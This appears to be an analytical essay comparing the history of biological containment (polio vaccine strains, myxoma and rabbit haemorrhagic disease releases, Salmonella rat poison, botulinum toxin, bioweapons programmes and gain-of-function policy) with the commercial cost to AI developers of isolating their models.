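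The United States stopped using the oral vaccine in 2000. Wild polio had stopped spreading there in 1979, and for the next two decades the vaccine itself caused nearly all of the country's polio, about eight cases a year. Americans could afford the injected vaccine, and they no longer had much need for a vaccine that spreads. Poorer countries with wild virus nearby kept the oral one. Both choices make sense if governments compare the paralysis a live vaccine prevents with the paralysis it causes.

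### The withdrawal of type 2

Health agencies made a similar judgement for the whole world when they withdrew the type 2 vaccine strain in April and May 2016. Laboratories had until the end of July to destroy or contain it, and GPEI's *Key Points About Poliovirus Containment* (2025) still groups it with the wild viruses that require certified containment.

Planners expected a few outbreaks after the withdrawal and kept a stockpile of vaccine containing only type 2. Countries needed the approval of the WHO's director-general to use it. The planners hoped to need the stockpile only briefly, but the outbreaks and emergency campaigns continued for years. In 2020 vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed more than 1,000 people.

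The difficulty is that the best remedy for an outbreak can also start the next one. An agency that counts harm to every child bears the full harm in the earlier inequality (*s* = 1), and it can measure both the hazard and the lost value in paralysed children. Leaving running costs and penalties aside, it should release the vaccine when

cases prevented > cases caused.

Coverage affects both how many cases a vaccination campaign prevents and how many it causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outbreak would paralyse 100 children if nobody responded. A campaign that reaches nearly every child might prevent 90 cases and later cause 10. A campaign that misses half the children might prevent 40 and cause 50, in which case the agency should not have used the vaccine.

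Falling immunity also increased both the benefit and the risk of using the type 2 vaccine. Children born after the withdrawal lacked gut immunity to type 2, so each year more children could catch the outbreak virus, and more could catch and pass on the vaccine virus. The emergency campaigns went ahead after this hazard had risen, so they are better evidence than the withdrawal that containment depends on net value.

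Officials may have misjudged the strain's value. In 2016 the type 2 component seemed to have almost no benefit left, since there was no wild type 2 to protect against. But routine doses had also been protecting children against vaccine-derived virus, and that protection faded once the doses stopped. An expert review commissioned by GPEI concluded in 2024 that the withdrawal had failed. Officials must rely on estimates of an agent's value, so they may contain an agent because their estimate is too low.

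### How many people the vaccine virus has paralysed

The 2022 count of type 2 cases below comes from WHO's *Polio Global update* (2025), and the other figures come from WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026).

| Year | Vaccine-derived type 2 cases | Wild polio cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 687 | 30 |
| 2023 | 396 | 12 |
| 2024 | 448 | 99 |
| 2025 | 228 | 52 |
| 2026, to 11 August | 80 | 18 |

Recent figures rise later because laboratories need time to confirm cases. GPEI had counted 161 type 2 cases for 2025 by mid-November that year, and the total is now 228. The figure of 80 cases for 2026 is already out of date. GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) lists 55 in the Democratic Republic of Congo alone by 23 September, compared with 27 in the August table and seven in all of 2025. Adding the 28 new cases there and one in Chad brings the world total to at least 109.

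Vaccination probably doesn't explain most of the fall in cases between 2024 and 2025. Yemen accounts for 156 of the 220 fewer cases, and GPEI says insecurity prevented any vaccination response in the north of the country, where nearly all of Yemen's 2025 cases occurred. The outbreak there may have slowed because the virus had already infected most of the children it could reach. Some cases may also be missing from the count, because samples from the north were waiting to be shipped to a laboratory.

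GPEI's certification commission calls the burden of vaccine-derived paralysis in Africa "unacceptable" and thinks vaccine-derived viruses have in effect replaced the wild ones there. Health agencies have responded by releasing more live vaccine, now mostly the newer type 2 strain, which is less likely to regain the ability to paralyse. When Malawi found vaccine-derived virus in Blantyre's sewage, its health ministry began a campaign with 1.7 million doses of the new vaccine, according to The Independent's *Malawi vaccinates a new generation of children against polio*. Down To Earth's *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (2026) reports that 142 million children across 17 African countries received some kind of polio vaccine between January and July 2026.

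Manufacturers gain from these campaigns too. GPEI's *Polio News* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the WHO approved the Indian company Biological E as a full manufacturer of the new vaccine. But governments and international agencies, not the company, decide when to release the virus, and they buy the vaccine to prevent paralysis.

But they don't bear all of the risk, because the virus crosses borders. In 2026 testers found vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus in sewage in Britain and Australia, which both rely on the inactivated vaccine. A government deciding whether to run a campaign may give less weight to an unvaccinated child abroad than to one at home. International oversight of the vaccine partly corrects for this. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for stopping type 2 outbreaks everywhere.

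### Do the containment rules follow use or hazard?

Containment rules differ between poliovirus strains, which allows a comparison that type 2 alone can't provide. The last column of this table comes from GPEI's *Poliovirus Containment Requirements, by Type* (2025). The two middle columns are rough judgements rather than official ratings.

| Virus | Useful outside the facility? | Would an escape add much danger? | Certified containment required by the end of 2026? |
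|---|---|---|---|
| Wild types 2 and 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wild type 1, in most countries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wild type 1, in Afghanistan and Pakistan | No | Little, since it already circulates there | No |
| Old type 2 vaccine strain | Only in emergencies | Yes, since immunity has fallen | Yes |
| Type 1 and 3 vaccine strains | Yes | Little, while children still receive them | No |
| New type 2 vaccine strain | Yes | Less than the old strain | No, under a temporary waiver |
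| S19, a group of extremely weakened strains for factories and laboratories | No | Very little | No, under a temporary waiver |

Value outside the laboratory does not by itself explain two of the rows. Wild type 1 has no use outside laboratories in Pakistan, yet the laboratories there are exempt. S19 strains are also exempt, although nobody gives them to children. Hazard explains both exemptions and all the other rows, since containing a virus in a laboratory does little to reduce the danger if the same virus is in the sewers outside.

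This weakens the case that polioviruses were contained because they had lost their value. Containing the type 1 and 3 vaccine strains in the future won't settle the question either, because GPEI expects an escape to do more harm once countries stop using the oral vaccine. GPEI hasn't decided what will happen to the new vaccine strains and S19 at that point. The best evidence that value matters is still the emergency use of the old type 2 strain.

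### Myxoma virus in Australia and France

A virus that kills rabbits is worth money to a landowner who has too many of them. Settlers released European rabbits in Australia in the nineteenth century, and by the 1940s hundreds of millions of them were eating grass that farmers wanted for sheep. Myxoma virus causes only a mild disease in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but the strain that Australia used killed more than 99 per cent of the European rabbits it infected.

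Australian authorities refused an early proposal to import myxoma virus, partly because people made a living from rabbit meat and fur. Government scientists later tested the virus on native and farm animals, and in 1950 they released it. Mosquitoes carried it across the south-east of the country that summer. Sheep farmers gained, probably by tens of millions of pounds within a few years, while trappers and fur dealers lost their trade. When an outbreak of encephalitis, a brain infection, frightened people in the same region, three leading scientists injected themselves with the virus to show that it was harmless to humans.

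The government owned the virus. It knew the virus was deadly to rabbits, had reasonable evidence that other animals were safe from it, and wanted the rabbits dead. The release was lawful and followed testing, so it was not a failure of containment.

France had no such process. In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired doctor, obtained the virus from a Swiss laboratory and infected two rabbits on his estate west of Paris. He said he had expected the estate's wall to keep the disease in. Within about two years it had killed most of the wild rabbits in France, and by 1953 it had reached Britain.

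Farmers and foresters were pleased, but hunters lost their most common game, and people who bred rabbits for meat lost their animals. A court fined Armand-Delille 5,000 francs, then worth about £5, and admirers later gave him a medal. The fine was trivial compared with the value of an estate without rabbits, and he paid almost nothing towards other people's losses. In Britain, some farmers moved sick rabbits onto their own land to spread the disease. Parliament made this an offence in 1954, but by then the virus was too widespread for the law to make much difference.

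### The virus that New Zealand refused

Myxoma gradually became less effective. Milder strains spread better because their hosts lived longer, and the surviving rabbits had more resistant offspring. In the 1990s Australia and New Zealand therefore studied a second virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus. It had appeared in China in 1984 and can kill a rabbit within two or three days.

Australian scientists began a trial in March 1995 in fenced pens on Wardang Island, off the coast of South Australia. By October the virus had escaped to the mainland, probably carried by flies. Officials tried to contain the outbreaks but soon gave up. Some landowners deliberately spread the virus, and in 1996 the government approved its use across the country.

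New Zealand's government took longer to decide. Rabbits were stripping the dry hills of the South Island, and farmers there were spending heavily on poison. Farmers' representatives and regional councils applied to import the virus. The agriculture ministry refused in July 1997 because officials weren't confident that the virus would work well or that they understood how it would spread. Opponents also worried that predators would eat more native birds if there were fewer rabbits, and that the virus might infect other species.

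In August the virus turned up near Cromwell, in the South Island. Someone had smuggled it in, and farmers admitted spreading it from property to property. The ministry restricted the movement of rabbits but could not stop the spread. In September, less than three months after refusing the application, the government made it legal for farmers to use the virus. No one was ever convicted of importing it.

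The official refusal failed because farmers had more to gain from the virus than to fear from the penalty. Each farmer stood to save money every year, while the public would bear most of any harm to wildlife. An illegal import could bring a prison sentence, but the chance of being caught was small. Once the virus was spreading, investigators could not easily tell who had brought it in.

The earlier model has a single owner, but here many people wanted the virus and any of them could have released it. If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of smuggling it in, and they act independently, the chance that nobody does is

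(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1,000 farmers each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of releasing the virus, the chance that none of them would release it is less than 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a ban on a living organism can fail even when nearly everyone obeys it. One successful release is enough because the virus then makes its own copies.

It also explains why the government reversed its decision so quickly. Keeping the virus out of New Zealand had some value in July, but by September the virus was established there, and enforcing the ban would have cost money while preventing little harm.

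The case is limited evidence about pathogens that infect people. The farmers believed the virus was harmless to humans, so they didn't have to fear for their families, as someone smuggling smallpox would. Nobody has since found a human case. The episode shows that a ban can fail when people gain from breaking it and aren't afraid of the agent. It is much weaker evidence that the farmers would have released something they feared.

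### *Salmonella* sold as rat poison

From around 1900, companies in Europe sold rat and mouse bait containing live *Salmonella*, which could also make their customers ill. The products had names such as Danysz virus, Ratin and Liverpool virus ("virus" could then mean any infectious poison). Rodents that ate the bait fell ill and might infect others, so buyers could hope to clear a whole barn with a small amount. The makers described the bacteria as harmless to people and farm animals.

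Farmers, shipowners and city governments bought the bait, but the risk fell on anyone who ate food contaminated by it or by an infected rat. Doctors soon linked these products to outbreaks of food poisoning. The link was hard to prove because *Salmonella* was already common in meat and eggs, and nobody could yet compare the genes of bacteria from a patient with those in a tin of bait. A seller could therefore expect to pay for very little of the harm, even where victims were entitled to sue.

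Germany banned the products in the 1930s, but Britain did not until the 1960s. International health bodies also advised against them. By the time of the British ban, the bacteria had lost much of their value because rats that survived became immune and warfarin, a chemical poison introduced around 1950, worked better. The German ban is harder to explain this way because it came before warfarin, although farmers could already buy other poisons.

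Some countries still allow the sale of *Salmonella* bait. Labiofam, a Cuban state company, makes one called Biorat and has sold it in Latin America, Africa and Asia. The company maintains that its strain doesn't harm people, but American health researchers who examined the product identified the bacteria as a type of *Salmonella* that causes human illness.

The rat poisons are fairly good evidence against the view that owners keep a human pathogen contained regardless of what they could earn by selling it. Sellers kept distributing *Salmonella* for decades after doctors had warned of the danger. However, *Salmonella* is much less hazardous than the organisms in a BSL-4 laboratory, and people were already catching it from food. The added danger was real but hard to see, which probably made the sales easier to defend.

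### Botulinum toxin: control the bulk, sell the dilution

Botulinum toxin is far deadlier than *Salmonella*, weight for weight, and far more valuable. The bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* makes the toxin, which paralyses muscles by blocking nerve signals. In the 1970s Alan Scott, an eye surgeon in San Francisco, began using tiny injections to relax the muscles that cause a squint. American regulators approved the medicine in 1989. Doctors now use it to treat muscle spasms, migraine, excessive sweating and wrinkles. Sales of Botox, the best-known brand, reached about $6 billion in 2024.

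Patients and manufacturers both benefit, and the patients who agree to the injection bear most of the risk. An overdose, or toxin that spreads from the injection site, can weaken the muscles used for swallowing and breathing. But a standard vial contains about five billionths of a gram of toxin, a small fraction of a lethal dose.

Governments have considered the bulk toxin as a weapon, and the United States puts it in the most strictly controlled group of biological agents. Laboratories that hold more than a small amount must register, secure their stocks and have federal authorities check their staff. The rules exempt approved medicines, so a clinic can keep vials without meeting these requirements.

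The two sets of rules can coexist because a toxin doesn't multiply. Nobody can grow more of it from a spilled or stolen vial, so the harm is limited by the vial's contents. Someone who wanted a dangerous quantity would have to collect and concentrate a very large number of expensive vials. Dilution doesn't protect against a living virus in this way. A child's gut can turn a drop of oral polio vaccine into billions of viral particles, which can then infect another child and multiply again.

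In the model, the manufacturer loses almost no sales by keeping the bulk stock contained, because no patient needs a concentrated dose. It would lose nearly all its sales if the vials had to be locked up too. A regulator can therefore be strict about the stock and lenient about the product, and the company has little reason to fight the strict rule as long as the lenient one stays in place.

The price of the medicine still tempts people to use research toxin instead. In 2004 a Florida doctor with a suspended licence injected himself and three other people with concentrated toxin meant for laboratory research. All four were hospitalised with paralysis, but nobody else was poisoned. He had bought the toxin as a cheap substitute for the licensed product, and the supplier had sold it to him even though it was labelled as not for use in humans.

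## What else could explain why pathogen containment lasted?

The pathogens in high-containment laboratories are worth little outside them, but they have other things in common. They can kill the people who work with them. Governments restrict them and run most of the laboratories that hold the worst ones. When one escapes, investigators can sometimes trace it. Any of these facts might have kept containment going for four decades even if live pathogens had sold for high prices.

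All of these explanations make the same prediction about the Ebola virus. Their predictions differ only in less typical cases, such as a virus that harms cattle but not people, a laboratory that nobody inspects, or a government that wants a disease as a weapon.

### Staff who fear infection

An accident with a dangerous virus would usually infect the person handling it first. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, Manheim says researchers agree to precautions because these are "aligned with their personal safety". Scientists often describe their own motives this way. When US agencies suspended dozens of pathogen research grants in 2025, the microbiologists' society ASM (2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations and quoted a researcher: "Nobody would want their staff or their students to get infected."

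Laboratory workers had good reason to be afraid. In 1976 Pike, who had earlier surveyed laboratories with Sulkin, published a compilation of 3,921 laboratory-acquired infections, of which 164, or about one in 24, were fatal. The five most common were brucellosis, Q fever, typhoid, viral hepatitis and tuberculosis. None of these requires a BSL-4 laboratory, so people in ordinary laboratories had reason to be careful. We can't tell from the total whether the work was becoming safer, because nobody knows how many people were doing it.

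If containment lasted because staff were protecting themselves, they should take less care with pathogens that don't infect people and with precautions that protect only the neighbours. The commercial argument gives no reason to expect either pattern. The Pirbright outbreak fits both, since foot-and-mouth virus almost never infects people and the neglected equipment was a drain, which protected the neighbours rather than the staff.

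From the 1950s the United States confined its foot-and-mouth research to Plum Island, off Long Island, because an escape could have ruined livestock farmers. The virus posed almost no danger to staff, so their safety can't explain the expense. Rules may matter most where researchers have no personal reason for caution. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that new American rules that year emphasised the risks of laboratory research to plants and animals.

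Fear of infection is also a less reliable safeguard than it sounds. A German safety manual already contained a warning against sucking liquids into glass tubes by mouth in 1919, but molecular biologists were still doing it in the 1970s. Manheim himself says the requirements to follow safety standards are weak and that people often ignore them.

In slides defending research on dangerous viruses, the virologist Duprex wrote that virologists reduce the risk "for ourselves, our staff and our communities". Self-interest gives researchers a strong reason to protect themselves and the colleagues who breathe the same air, but much less reason to protect a community several miles away, which depends on the laboratory's filters and drains.

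An AI researcher's health doesn't depend on whether a model is connected to the internet. So if fear of infection kept pathogens contained, biocontainment is a poor guide to AI for a reason unrelated to commercial value.

### Laws and funding conditions

If law explains containment, laboratories should contain their pathogens badly where the rules are weak, even if those pathogens are just as dangerous and have just as little commercial value outside the laboratory as pathogens held under strict rules.

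American laboratories adopted containment without much legal pressure. At the end of the 1980s they had a voluntary national code, and no national authority regulated work that stayed within one state. In 1996 Congress ordered controls on transfers of the most dangerous agents. After someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress required laboratories to register before they could hold those agents. By then, BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories had been running for years. In testimony to the US Senate, Wolinetz (2024) described the American system as evolving as new threats emerged.

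Funders can impose rules where the law does not. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding immediately and go up to five years without new money for life sciences. For a university that depends on federal grants, this could be a much heavier penalty than a fine. An institution that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to supervise its research in an equivalent way.

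A case in California suggests what can happen where those conditions don't apply. In December 2022, a local inspector in Reedley noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside, a private company that sold medical test kits was keeping nearly a thousand mice and a large collection of vials, some labeled HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. The company had no federal research grant to lose. This fits the prediction, but it is only one case, and the company was also trying to save money, so either weak oversight or the profit motive could explain the poor conditions in the warehouse.

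Penalties don't always make owners honest, either. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in a laboratory, and the university did not report the infection, although the law required it to. After a campaign group uncovered the case, CDC suspended the university's work with the most tightly controlled pathogens, and the university later paid $1 million. The threat of punishment may have encouraged the university to keep quiet.

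Comparing countries would be a better test, but hardly any country publishes reliable accident figures. Accidents also lead to rules, so a country might have strict rules because of its bad record. China, for example, issued its biosafety regulations in 2004, the year SARS escaped several times from a single Chinese laboratory.

Law and funding probably help maintain containment today, especially for the most tightly controlled agents. They explain much less about why containment lasted during the years when American laboratories were following a voluntary code.

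### Few owners, mostly public

Containment may have lasted because few institutions held the most dangerous pathogens and they hardly competed with each other. A company that pays for careful containment has higher costs than a careless rival and may lose customers to it, but a public health institute has no customers to lose. If this explanation is right, containment should loosen as more organizations acquire these pathogens.

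Smallpox is the best evidence that containment lasted because few laboratories held the pathogens. Dozens of laboratories had the virus in the mid-1970s. By the mid-1980s only two did, one in the United States and one in Russia, and the WHO inspects both. With so few owners, neither has to worry that a competitor is saving money by skipping safety measures. But the WHO had persuaded the other laboratories to give up the virus because it was dangerous, so the small number of owners is partly a result of strict containment.

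Similarly, when the US resumed funding in 2017 for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, Grens reported in *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens* that only a few laboratories would qualify.

The spread of BSL-3 laboratories is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Most countries now have at least one, and governments have not abandoned the standard. Public institutions also compete, if only for discoveries. For example, the university group that used an uncertified plasmid was racing others for the insulin gene.

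Public ownership seems to remove a commercial temptation, but it doesn't seem to make anyone especially careful. The Cambridge Working Group (2014), scientists who wanted limits on creating new pandemic pathogens, said that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week, on average, in American academic and government laboratories. Without knowing how much work those laboratories did, we can't say whether companies would have done better.

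### Harm that investigators can trace

A laboratory's owner has more to fear from an escape if investigators can trace it to the laboratory. If this fear explains why containment lasted, containment should be strictest for rare diseases, because a single case suggests a laboratory escape, and looser for common ones.

In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox. The disease no longer occurred naturally anywhere, so suspicion immediately fell on the smallpox laboratory on the floor below her darkroom. The makers of *Salmonella* rat poison were harder to blame for an infection, because their customers' neighbours could have caught the same illness from contaminated eggs.

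These cases fit, but investigators often can't trace an infection to its cause. In Sulkin and Pike's 1951 survey of laboratory infections, recognised accidents explained only 215 cases, or 16 per cent. For most of the rest, nobody knew how the person had caught the disease. That uncertainty might not help an employer avoid blame, since the laboratory is the obvious likely source of a worker's rare infection even if nobody remembers an accident, but it does make it harder to learn which precaution failed. In *Laboratory-Associated Infections*, Byers and Harding argue that systematic reporting would help people assess containment practices, and that laboratory workers are still at risk.

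Larger outbreaks can be even harder to trace. In 1977 an influenza virus almost identical to strains from the 1950s appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has identified a specific one. The origin of COVID-19 is also disputed. If either virus came from a laboratory, the laboratory's owner has paid nothing for the harm.

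Genetic sequencing has made it much easier to trace a leaked pathogen to its source, as when Dutch investigators matched virus in sewage to one of 51 employees. If the risk of being traced makes laboratories more careful, their containment should have improved as sequencing did, even when the commercial value of their pathogens stayed the same. Polio containment did become stricter over that period, but the stated reason was that eradication was getting closer.

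### Did danger or restriction remove the market?

The lack of a market for dangerous pathogens may be a result of containment rather than one of its causes, as in the commercial argument. Perhaps nobody sells live Ebola virus because it is lethal and the law restricts it.

If containment lasted because of the law, companies have never looked very hard for commercial uses of dangerous pathogens. A firm won't spend millions developing a product it expects never to be allowed to sell. Estimates of lost value that are based on existing products would then be too low, because they leave out products nobody tried to make.

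If dangerous pathogens have no commercial value because they are dangerous, then containing them does sacrifice little value. But the danger would explain both the lack of customers and the containment, so the low value would have done little to cause containment.

Botulinum toxin shows that a commercial use can appear unexpectedly. For decades hardly anyone would have guessed that it could earn billions. Alan Scott, the eye surgeon who turned it into a medicine, got his supply from Edward Schantz, a biochemist who had purified the toxin for the American weapons programme. But regulators approved the medicine in 1989, before Congress imposed the modern controls on the most dangerous agents, so the case doesn't show that an inventor could do the same now.

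HIV has also turned out to be useful because it is very good at inserting genes into human cells. Companies have removed the genes it needs to multiply and use the disabled virus to deliver new genes in some cancer treatments. Patients receive cells altered by this virus and can't catch HIV from it.

When people find a use for a dangerous organism, they often make it safer before they sell it, so it no longer counts as a dangerous pathogen. This partly explains why dangerous pathogens seem to have no market.

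Restrictions can also keep research from producing anything valuable. In its letter, ASM said that the 2025 suspensions had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years, and so halted work on new drugs and diagnostic tests. It warned that researchers might leave the field. Someone counting the resulting products in ten years could find few and wrongly conclude that the work had never been worth much.

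Whatever the reason for the missing market, pathogen containment is weak evidence about whether owners would keep something contained if they could profit from taking it outside the laboratory. But if containment itself prevented a market from forming, that affects what a government might do, because a restriction may be much easier to impose before anyone has built a business on the thing it restricts.

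### Diseases as weapons

Governments have wanted pathogens for use outside the laboratory without planning to sell them. The United States ran a biological weapons programme from the Second World War until 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced these weapons and limited the work to defence. The country destroyed its stockpile over the next few years.

American officials doubted that biological weapons were much use. Their effects depended on the weather and took days to appear, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Renouncing biological weapons might also discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The United States therefore gave up something it didn't value highly, which fits the commercial argument if that argument covers military value as well as money.

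The Soviet Union made the opposite choice. It signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were valuable, and the treaty had no inspectors to catch them, so in the earlier inequality the lost value was high and the expected penalty was low.

The ownership explanation fits the Soviet programme poorly, because the programme belonged to a single government with no commercial rivals. The idea that traceable harm keeps owners careful also fits it poorly. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Manheim describes breaches of the weapons ban in recent decades as a few small, unsuccessful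 attempts, which is too reassuring if it is meant to cover the Soviet programme.

The Soviet biological weapons programme broke a ban on having such weapons, which is different from letting pathogens out. A stored weapon can be valuable because it may deter an enemy or be ready for a war. Soviet scientists worked behind barriers and in protective clothing like their American counterparts, and the Sverdlovsk release was an accident. The programme is good evidence that a state will break a rule that demands a large sacrifice, but weaker evidence that it will abandon everyday containment.

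Military planners wanted to know how microbes would spread in the open air, and they couldn't find out indoors. In 1950 the US Navy sprayed *Serratia* bacteria, which it believed were harmless, over San Francisco. Eleven patients at a local hospital then developed *Serratia* infections and one of them died, although nobody proved that the Navy's bacteria were responsible. In 1971 smallpox infected ten people in the Soviet port of Aralsk and killed three. A former Soviet general later blamed a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, but his explanation is disputed. If he was right, the Soviet government deliberately released one of the worst human pathogens to learn something it couldn't learn in a laboratory.

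### When laboratories worked at a lower level

Most pressure on containment has had more to do with getting work done than with weapons. In early 2020, hospitals and public health laboratories needed to test large numbers of people for SARS-CoV-2. The CDC and the WHO let them do routine diagnostic tests at BSL-2 and recommended BSL-3 for growing the virus. If every test had required a BSL-3 laboratory, most hospitals couldn't have done any.

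The lower containment level applied to a less dangerous procedure. A standard diagnostic test copies fragments of the virus's genetic material without growing the virus, and technicians can often inactivate a sample before they begin. It would therefore be misleading to call this a sacrifice of safety for speed, although the need for speed was a strong reason to distinguish quickly between testing for the virus and growing it.

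West Nile virus is a clearer case, because the recommended containment level fell for work with the live virus. Earlier editions of the American biosafety manual recommended BSL-3, but the 2020 edition recommends BSL-2, even though the virus occasionally causes a fatal brain infection and there is no vaccine for people. The change made research and surveillance cheaper and easier.

However, West Nile virus had reached New York in 1999 and spread across the country within a few years. Mosquitoes now infect far more Americans than laboratories could. Because the virus already circulates in the country, as wild polio does in Pakistan, strict containment prevents less harm than it did when the virus was foreign. Convenience and the smaller hazard both favoured the change, so we can't tell how much convenience contributed. Neither decision depended on a company wanting to sell the virus.

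### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The dispute over "gain-of-function" research is better evidence of what scientists will and won't give up. The term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but the dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread. The dispute became public in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets.

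Supporters of the research worried early on about losing it. In a 2012 article quoted in Wain-Hobson's *The Fauci factor*, Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious-disease institute, wrote that debating the public's concerns could "delay or even immobilize" important experiments. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes the work, reads this as an attempt to make critics look like enemies of public health. That reading seems a little harsh, since Fauci also wrote that scientists had a responsibility to address the concerns.

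In 2014, accidents involving smallpox, anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories revived the argument over research on dangerous pathogens. The Cambridge Working Group called for a thorough reassessment of safety. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that the research was essential and could be done safely, and that its benefits were hard to weigh in advance because they were often unexpected. Fouchier and Kawaoka, who were among the people with the most to lose from a restriction, belonged to Scientists for Science, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*.

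In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH had initially identified 18 projects that might be affected, and the accompanying review was supposed to take 12 months (U.S. Government, 2014). An agency head could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

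Within two months of pausing funding, NIH let five MERS studies and two influenza studies resume, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). The MERS researchers wanted a virus that would sicken mice so that they could test vaccines and drugs. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* explains that the natural virus doesn't work in any small laboratory animal. NIH eventually granted exceptions to 10 of the 21 halted projects, as TheBlaze (2017) reported, citing the *New York Times*. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, more than three years after it began.

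Something similar happened in 2024, when the White House extended special review to more experiments. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new rules were narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists. Their objections may be why the rules were narrowed.

President Donald Trump's executive order of May 2025 went much further, suspending federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy was in place. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that some researchers welcomed the order, while others feared that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk studies. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

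The policy is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent board will review borderline proposals. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the planned implementation date. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping such work nationwide would take a new law, because the policy applies only to institutions with federal funding.

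Scientists remain divided. ASM (2026) said that shutting down some of this research would impede the response to future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the effects of the new U.S. policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, praised much of the policy. Lipsitch and Wain-Hobson are not known for doing the disputed experiments, so they may have less to lose than Fouchier or Kawaoka.

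Even opponents of the ban were not asking to take viruses out of sealed laboratories. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training so that the research is safe. This would follow from the commercial argument if "value" includes knowledge and careers. Researchers keep nearly all of the knowledge under containment but would lose it under a ban, so they support containment and many of them fight the ban, although no one is selling anything. They may also believe that the experiments save lives, and their public statements can't show which motive is stronger.

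### How the explanations compare

Several of these causes can work together. A laboratory may maintain its filters because the staff are frightened, the funder insists and nobody would gain by removing them. The last row extends the commercial argument to include military and scientific value.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff fear infection | Less care with pathogens that spare people, and with drains and exhaust air | Mixed: Pirbright fits, Plum Island does not |
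| Law and funding conditions | Worse containment where rules are weak | Plausible for recent decades, weak for the years of voluntary codes |
| Few, mostly public owners | Looser containment as owners multiply or compete | Weak: BSL-3 has spread widely, and public owners have many accidents |
| Traceable harm | More care with rare diseases than with common ones | Good for smallpox and rat poison, poor for Sverdlovsk |
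| Danger or restriction removed the market | Uses appear when someone makes the agent safer | Good for botulinum toxin and HIV, but hard to test for uses nobody has tried |
| Lost value | Resistance when a rule takes away an agent's use, even if the danger is unchanged | Good for the Soviet programme and the gain-of-function dispute |

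## What would isolation cost an AI developer?

A company whose main business is selling access to its AI models would lose nearly all its income if it isolated them. Customers now pay Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about $17 billion every three months. An institute that keeps Ebola virus in a sealed room gives up almost no income, so the commercial argument's claim that isolation costs an AI developer far more seems right.

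Isolation would cost an AI developer less than the income it lost, because a developer without customers would also have lower expenses. One company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised billions of dollars without selling anything.

### How contact with the world earns money

Developers earn money from their models' contact with the outside world in four ways. The simplest is selling answers. Customers send the model questions or documents and pay for its replies through a subscription or a fee based on the amount of text. An isolated system could serve very few people if a few operators had to carry every question in and every reply out.

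Customers also pay for systems that use tools, meaning other software the model can operate. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits a customer's files and runs the resulting code. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and growing. Isolation would end this kind of product, because the system needs access to the customer's computers.

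Developers also learn from how people use their models. When people correct a model or give up on it, they show the developer what to fix in the next version. Business customers contribute less, since developers generally promise not to train on their data without permission.

Finally, sales help a developer raise money ahead of its rivals. A developer has to pay for computing capacity long before the model it is training earns anything, and investors are more willing to fund a company whose revenue is growing. Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that the company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the latest rate, so Anthropic is relying on further growth.

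### Do systems that act beat systems that advise?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that developers who confine their systems to giving advice will lose to developers who don't. He calls a system that only advises, such as a navigation app, a tool, and one that acts, such as a self-driving car, an agent.

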